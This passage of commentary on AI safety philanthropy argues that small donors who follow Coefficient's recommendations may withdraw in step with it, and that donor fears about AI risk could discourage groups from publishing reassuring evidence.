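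In AI safety, many small donors read the same recommendations and know the same people. If they give because Coefficient's staff praised a group, they may stop when those staff lose confidence in it, which is also when the group loses its main grant. Donors who reached their own view of the group are more likely to stay. Transformer similarly argued that donations from Anthropic's employees can correct Coefficient's blind spots only if the employees don't leave their decisions to Coefficient.

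Small donors can also put pressure on a group. Someone who gives because they think AI could kill everyone may stop if the group publishes evidence that the danger is smaller than it had thought. Losing one donor would hardly matter, but hundreds might leave over the same report. A group that depends on such donors could then find it as hard to publish reassuring evidence as a group that depends on an AI company finds it to publish evidence of danger.
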